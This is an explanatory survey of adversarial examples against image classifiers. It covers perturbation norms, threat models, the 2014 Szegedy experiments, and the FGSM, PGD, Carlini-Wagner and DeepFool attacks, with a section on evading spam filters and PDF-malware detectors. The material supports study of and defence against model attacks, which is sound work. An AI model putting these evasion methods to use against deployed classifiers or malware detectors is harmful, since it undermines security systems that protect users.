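# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations and adversarial training, from Szegedy et al. (2014) to Madry et al. (2018) and vision-language models

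## Image classifiers, small perturbations and how they are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed by optimisation, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one chosen by an attacker. The changed input is called an adversarial example. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers have studied adversarial perturbations most closely in these models since Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too slight for people to notice could make accurate classifiers fail. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute adversarial examples against the model's current weights and train the model on them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this defence its standard form. Researchers have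 since applied both the attacks and the defence to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In "poisoning", by contrast, the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers mostly divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as one point, x, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length. The attacked image is x + δ, and its values must also lie between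 0 and 1 for it to be a valid image.

A classifier is a function f that turns x into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. In a neural network, f is a long chain of simple steps. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, write an artificial neuron, the network's basic unit, as y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b). The neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to the sum. A layer is a set of neurons with the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The symbol θ stands for all the weights and constants in the network, and a modern network may have billions of them.

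Training a classifier requires a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong its answer is when the correct label is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which converts the classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Training a network means searching for weights that make the loss small on average over a large set of labelled images. The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇θL, which has one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The training program takes a few images at a time, computes ∇θL, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Backpropagation, the algorithm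 that computes the gradient, applies the chain rule layer by layer from the last layer back to the first. As Trusov and colleagues point out, this search is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, although in practice it tends to find good ones.

The backward computation that gives the gradient with respect to the weights can also continue to the input and yield ∇xL, the gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for a pixel's red value is −2, lowering that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to find which way to change each of the 3,072 values to raise the loss on the correct label. Unlike training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

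### The size of a perturbation

An attack is only of interest if the change to the image is small, because a large enough change turns any image into any other. Most of the literature measures the size of the change, δ, with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in the 32 × 32 image by 8/255, some up and some down, the largest change is 8/255, so the ℓ∞ size is about 0.031. Each squared change is about 0.00098, and all 3,072 add up to about 3.02. The square root of that sum is the ℓ2 size, about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes one value by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, both norms are 0.5. This change is less than a third the size of the first when measured by ℓ2, but about sixteen times as large when measured by ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit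 therefore allows a faint change to every value at once, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels.

ℓ2 sizes also depend on how many numbers the image contains. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a change of only 4/255 to each value already has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. One cannot carry an ℓ2 figure from small images to large ones and expect it to mean the same thing.

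The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may choose any valid image in a box around x, and with an ℓ2 budget, any valid image in a ball around x. The budgets in common use are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier work, on the grounds that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. This is a weaker condition than invisibility, and whether perturbations with a small norm also look small to people is a separate question.

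### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They say researchers should specify a threat model even if they have no interest in security. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who can alter an image without limit can always cause an error.

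An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference matters most when there are many classes. With a thousand categories, some of them closely related, an untargeted attack can succeed merely by swapping one category for a similar one. In other applications, only one direction of error helps the attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as harmless is a serious failure but the reverse error may not matter.

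Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and so can compute ∇xL exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the output probabilities, some see only the final label, and some cannot query the model at all. Even without queries, an attacker can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available and try it on the target. If the perturbation also works on the target, it is said to have transferred. NIST adds a "gray-box" category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

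Although NIST describes black-box attacks as more practical, Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle. Under this rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. White-box evaluation is also the stricter test, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, though the converse does not hold.

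A more serious complaint is that real attackers have no particular reason to respect a norm limit such as ℓ∞. They can rotate a picture, put a sticker on an object or replace the image altogether. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models are "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too, so the restricted problem is worth solving first. Croce and colleagues similarly treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

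### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images, and still right on 4,000 of them after an attacker has perturbed each one, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Images that the model misclassified before the attack count as errors in both figures. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the fraction of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. In this example, it is 5,500 out of 9,500, or 58%.

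Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and Croce and colleagues define it this way. Nobody can compute that share for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore run a stated attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

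Another way to measure robustness, without fixing a perturbation budget, is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's predicted class for each image and average the sizes. In ℓ2, the size of this perturbation is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes.

Either way, the measurement concerns the worst case, and random testing is a poor substitute because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, and would have trouble telling it from a system that never fails.

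### Three datasets and their customary budgets

Most of the experiments on classifiers use three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Images | Numbers per image | Classes | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | ℓ∞: 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour pictures, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | ℓ∞: 8/255 (0.031); ℓ2: 0.5 |
| ImageNet | colour pictures, often resized to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | ℓ∞: 4/255 (0.016) |

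MNIST is the easiest of these datasets and has by far the largest perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. Such a change is easy to see, but the digits stay legible because they are close to pure white on pure black. Mądry and colleagues also point out that the budget has an upper limit, because an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

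CIFAR-10 is the field's standard dataset because its images are small enough to make computationally heavy experiments practical. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: aeroplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The two customary perturbation budgets, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses, are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over the whole image can change each value by only about 2.3/255, so robust accuracy under one budget is a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other. Older papers may also use different units. Mądry and colleagues leave CIFAR-10 values on the scale from 0 to 255, so the budget they write as 8 is the same as 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

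ImageNet's pictures are the closest to ordinary photographs. They vary in size, and models resize them differently, which slightly complicates comparisons. The usual ℓ∞ budget is half the one used for CIFAR-10.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are puzzling because the same classifiers hardly react to random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested two standard ImageNet networks on 20,480 images. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient until the answer changed, which worked for 94.2% of the images on one network and 97.1% on the other. In most cases no value moved by more than 0.1, which is about six times the customary budget. They then tested each successfully attacked image with 2,000 random perturbations of the same ℓ2 size as the attack, and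 virtually none of the answers changed. Noise five times as large also had virtually no effect. At ten times the size, only 2.5% of the images on one network and 1.4% on the other changed class under even one of the 2,000 perturbations. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Across 45 small networks, each trained to tell two classes apart, the attack worked on 79.5% of test images on average, while noise of equal size never affected more than 0.3% of the vulnerable images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already estimated how large this gap should be. If the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, noise in a random direction has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values in the image. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image at 224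 × 224. A classifier can therefore pass every test with random noise even though a small step along the gradient would change its answer for almost every image.

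## The 2014 experiments that found imperceptible perturbations

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were rewording messages to get past machine-learning filters years before anyone reported imperceptible perturbations of photographs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between a filter and an adversary, in which every change to a message has a cost to the adversary. An adversary who knows the filter looks for the lowest-cost altered message that the filter will accept, which the paper called the "minimum cost camouflage". The image experiments of 2014 addressed much the same problem, with the size of the perturbation as the cost.

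Many early spam filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and blocked the message if the total was too high. Biggio (2025), in the talk *Wild Patterns*, gives an example where "start" has a weight of +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each. A message with all five words scores +6, and the filter blocks anything above zero. The spammer respells two words as "st4rt" and "b4ng", which removes 3 points, and adds "campus", which has a weight of −4. The total falls to −1, so the message gets through, and people can still read it.

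Spammers seldom know a filter's weights, but Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that they can evade a linear filter by sending test messages and seeing only which ones it blocks. An attacker can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of added or removed words, and the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek also measured how many words had to be added to real spam. Adding 150 words or fewer, chosen without any feedback from the filter, got half of the blocked messages past either of two common types of filter. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough.

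For a while, nonlinear classifiers looked safer than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their strongest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files, while the same attack evaded a linear detector half the time. Biggio and Roli (2017) recall in their survey *Wild Patterns* that their group suspected the attack was wrong for a nonlinear target and that one using the gradient would work better.

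Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built that attack. It lowers the classifier's "malicious" score by taking small steps along the gradient, and whenever a step goes beyond a fixed distance from the original input, it moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. They first tried it on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and altered a handwritten 3 until it was classified as a 7. On PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, five to ten additions almost always evaded a linear detector. Attacks computed on a surrogate classifier trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well as those computed on the real one. Neural networks were harder to evade, apparently because their scores were almost flat in many places, which left the gradient close to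 zero. Adding a term to the attack that moved the file towards known harmless files overcame much of this difficulty.

### A different starting point

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were studying what deep networks learn, not security, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared online in December 2013 and at the ICLR conference in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output, and expected to see a different background or a reshaped object. The changes were almost invisible. The paper's other main finding concerns the meaning of individual neurons. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy says that he found the first examples in 2011 and set them aside until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper.

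Biggio and Roli reasonably object to the common habit of dating the whole field from this paper, since gradient-based evasion, the distance limit and the use of a surrogate were all in print by 2013. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that perturbations too small to see could fool networks that were then among the best at recognising photographs. They also showed that perturbations transfer between networks with different designs and different training data, and they tried an early form of adversarial training. Their optimisation problem fixed the wrong answer and minimised the distance, which suits a study of how sensitive a network is. Biggio's group had instead made the classifier as wrong as possible within a fixed distance, which suits an attacker who wants to be sure of success.

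### The search for the smallest perturbation

Given an image x of m values and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f(x) now stands for the predicted label. The solution is the valid image closest to x that the network assigns to l. The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser, since a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They therefore put the loss in its place:

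minimise c|r| + L(θ, x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss on the target label. If c is too large, r stays close to zero and the label does not change, but if it is too small, the perturbation is bigger than the attack needs. Szegedy et al. used a line search to find the value of c at which the attack only just works. For each value they tried, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel value within its limits.

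Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, repeated the attack and described the full search for the constant. They multiplied the loss by the constant, instead of the perturbation's size. They doubled the constant from a tiny starting value until the attack succeeded, then repeatedly halved the interval between a value that failed and one that succeeded.

This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were a convex function of the image. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and L-BFGS can stop at any of them, so a smaller perturbation may exist elsewhere. The published sizes are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that would work. Tabacof and Valle note that the problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier if the attacker will accept any wrong label. The images that a linear classifier assigns to the correct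 class form a convex region, but the attacker has to search outside that region, and the outside of a convex region is generally not convex.

### Results on photographs and digits

Szegedy and colleagues found a perturbation for every image they tried, on every network. They measured its size, which they called the distortion, as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, √(Σrᵢ²/m). For AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen images, or about 1.7 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The network labelled the perturbed images, including one of a school bus, as ostriches.

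On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0% for a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read them.

They then gave the perturbed images to other models. In one experiment on MNIST training images, perturbations made for the 200-neuron network caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, but only 2.7% in a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. All these models had learned from the same digits, so the experiment could not show whether the flaws came from the training set or were more general.

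To separate the effects of network design and training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design (two hidden layers of 100 neurons each), while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 neurons. They then perturbed the test images to fool each network in turn and recorded the errors of all three networks on each perturbed set.

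| Test images perturbed against | Distortion | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| none (Gaussian noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| none (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

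Perturbations made for A gave C an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raised C's error rate to 43%, while noise at 0.1 caused only 2.7%. A likely reason is that the smallest perturbation that fools A stops just past A's decision boundary. C's boundary lies in a slightly different place, and a longer step in the same direction often crosses it too.

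### Why overfitting is a poor explanation

A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample that do not hold for new data. If adversarial perturbations exploited such accidents, those made for A should have had little more effect on C than noise, because C had never seen any of A's training images. The linear classifier is further evidence, because it was about as easy to fool as the larger networks even though its 7,850 adjustable numbers are too few to memorise 60,000 digits. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a talk soon afterwards, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, that these networks do well on new images from the same source, so they are not overfitting in any obvious sense.

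The transfer results show that separately trained networks share weaknesses, and that those weaknesses do not depend on the particular images each network was trained on. They do not rule out overfitting altogether. At the smallest successful perturbation size, C still correctly classified about 94% of the perturbed images that fooled A, so much of each perturbation's effect was specific to one network. The two halves of MNIST also come from the same collection and share any quirks it has.

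### The first adversarial training

If networks share these weaknesses, training on adversarial examples might remove some of them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a network that had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

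The method worked only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and used the results to train the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image itself.

These figures are errors on unmodified digits. Szegedy and colleagues were testing whether adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy, and they did not report how well the trained network resisted a new attack. Shalizi suspected that the training might merely move the adversarial examples somewhere else. The gain in ordinary accuracy is also slight, since the difference between 1.2% and 1.3% is ten of the 10,000 test digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concede that nobody had shown the procedure to beat dropout on a leading benchmark. They attribute this partly to the amount of computation needed, because every training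 example required its own L-BFGS search.

### Lipschitz bounds

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how far a small change to an image could move a network's output. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every x and r, so φ stretches any distance by a factor of at most L. A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network. For a fully connected layer, the bound is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The fixed non-linear function in AlexNet, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs.

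Szegedy et al. computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of all eight is about 790,000, so the bounds do not rule out a tiny perturbation changing the output enormously.

A small Lipschitz bound would prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a confidently classified image, but a large one does not show that any perturbation is amplified that much, because the layers need not all stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the bound for the pair is their product, 100, yet together they leave every input unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest penalising the bounds during training. Later researchers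 used the same inequality to prove robustness.

The bounds are a weak explanation of adversarial examples. Shalizi objected that a Lipschitz constant describes a function over its whole domain, whereas adversarial examples concern its behavior near particular images. The inequality also depends only on the length of r, so it allows random noise to do as much damage as an adversarial perturbation of equal size. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain transfer either.

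### Rare but dense "pockets"

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in test sets or result from random noise. The pockets would also be dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies close to practically every image. A member of Shalizi's audience observed that errors on such a set need not raise a classifier's average error at all, which would explain how a classifier could be highly accurate and still be vulnerable near practically every image.

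The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally right, because the rationals take up no length on the number line, while adversarial images take up some volume in the space of images. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong label has the highest score at one image, by however small a margin, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that image.

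Tabacof and Valle measured how stable these regions are by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 random draws at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move the images completely out of the wrong class, especially on ImageNet. Adversarial examples are therefore not isolated points, though they were less stable under noise than the original images.

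There also seem to be a great many such regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 ImageNet pictures, push each one into its own arbitrarily chosen class. From this, the paper uses a simple model to estimate the number of distinct high-confidence regions around every image as the number of classes raised to the power of the number of pictures, or 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 classes and 100 pictures. The part of the guess that places an adversarial example near almost every image has lasted, but Goodfellow and colleagues soon dropped the idea of scattered pockets in favour of an explanation based on how nearly linear these networks are.

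## How gradients are used to compute a perturbation

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search needed many gradient computations for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one and which they derived from a linear classifier.

Suppose a classifier computes a single score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ from n input values. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε without regard to the others, and so can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

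δ = ε·sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn, where m is the mean size of the weights. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with their number.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, n is 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the change to each value adds 0.00007 to the score, and all the changes together add about 10.5. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the typical shift would be εm√n, or about 0.027. The first shift is √n, or about 388, times the second, which is the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues estimated for a nearly flat decision boundary. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds by about 36,000, while a shift of 0.027 changes them by less than 3%.

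FGSM is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network has no single weight vector w, but close to a given image the gradient plays the same part. For a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇xL(θ, x, y),

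which is linear in δ. The argument for the linear classifier then gives

δ = ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)).

Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel value that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This doesn't weaken the attack under an ℓ∞ budget, because each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

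On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, misclassified 99.9% of the digits perturbed by FGSM. A maxout network, a deep network whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the network GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. This ε equals the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as a sign that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Later researchers have disputed this explanation.

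### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance ε. The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and its signs may have changed well before the end of the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore applied FGSM repeatedly in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel value that had moved more than ε from its original. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and treated the method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. Biggio's group had used much the same scheme of steps and projections in 2013. The attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative, hence the name. It works as follows:

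1. Choose a random image within the perturbation budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest image that the budget allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

If xᵗ is the image after t steps and Π is the projection, each round computes

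xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇xL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and to the valid pixel range. For an ℓ2 budget, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if its length exceeds ε.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 can then end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose that the random start puts it at 103, and that its gradient is positive for five steps and then negative:

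| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 103 |
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 6 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 7 | − | 104 | 104 |

The projection first takes effect at step 3 and holds the value at 108 until the gradient changes sign. The sign can change while this value stays at 108, because the other 3,071 values are still changing and the gradient at one pixel depends on all of them. If the gradient was also positive at the original image, FGSM would have moved the value to 108 and left it there.

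Against an undefended network, the extra steps matter much more when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer than when any mistake will do. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared the one-step and many-step methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each. In untargeted attacks, both methods always succeeded, with the same average perturbation size of 0.004. When the target class was chosen at random, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of the pictures and the many-step method on 99%.

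An attacker who must use the same ε for every picture has more to gain from iterating. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and the iterative attack on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, but raising ε to 32 lowered accuracy little further. The iterative attack caused more errors with finer perturbations.

The gap is also clear on networks trained to resist attack. One of Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

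PGD can still stop at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the box, yet for each image their loss values were very similar. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find them. Small differences in loss can still determine whether a label changes. On their robust MNIST network, giving a 40-step attack 20 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

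### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t, and looked for a better objective. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i before conversion into a probability, so f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and the attack then only has to reduce the size of the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack raise the target's score above the others by a margin. The attack also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over wᵢ. It therefore needs no clipping and can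 use any standard optimiser.

The choice of f matters because a single constant c has to suit the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's score rises almost linearly, but its probability stays close to zero for most of the way, then climbs steeply. Carlini and Wagner report that, for an objective based on probabilities, the average gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end. On MNIST, with random targets, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the difference in scores.

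In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, previously the best method. A related ℓ∞ attack could make the network misclassify an image by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The drawback is that the method needs a lot of computation. When comparing objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. Rony (2019) set out to reduce this computation in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*.

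The attack is best known for its result on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The developer trains a network on the output probabilities of an identical one. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant, typically 100, before converting them into probabilities, and the second network learns to produce much larger scores to compensate. The developer then removes the division, which pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss usually rounds to zero and gives an attacker no direction in which to change the input.

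Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores directly, and it succeeded on every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Distillation gave little protection, raising the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool the CIFAR-10 network only from 0.33 to 0.60. It had blocked particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples, a failure researchers now call gradient masking.

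### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to anything else. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier for two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the class. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way to it is straight along w:

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂².

If f(x) = 3 and w has length 2, for example, the distance to the boundary is 3/2.

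For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest one. Because the result often lands on the boundary, the method finally enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image across. It usually needed fewer than three iterations.

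On ImageNet, the ℓ2 length of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's. FGSM's perturbations were 13 to 25 times as long when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose ε to fool the network on 90% of the images. Measuring in ℓ2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel by the full ε. When the researchers measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on smaller datasets, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large.

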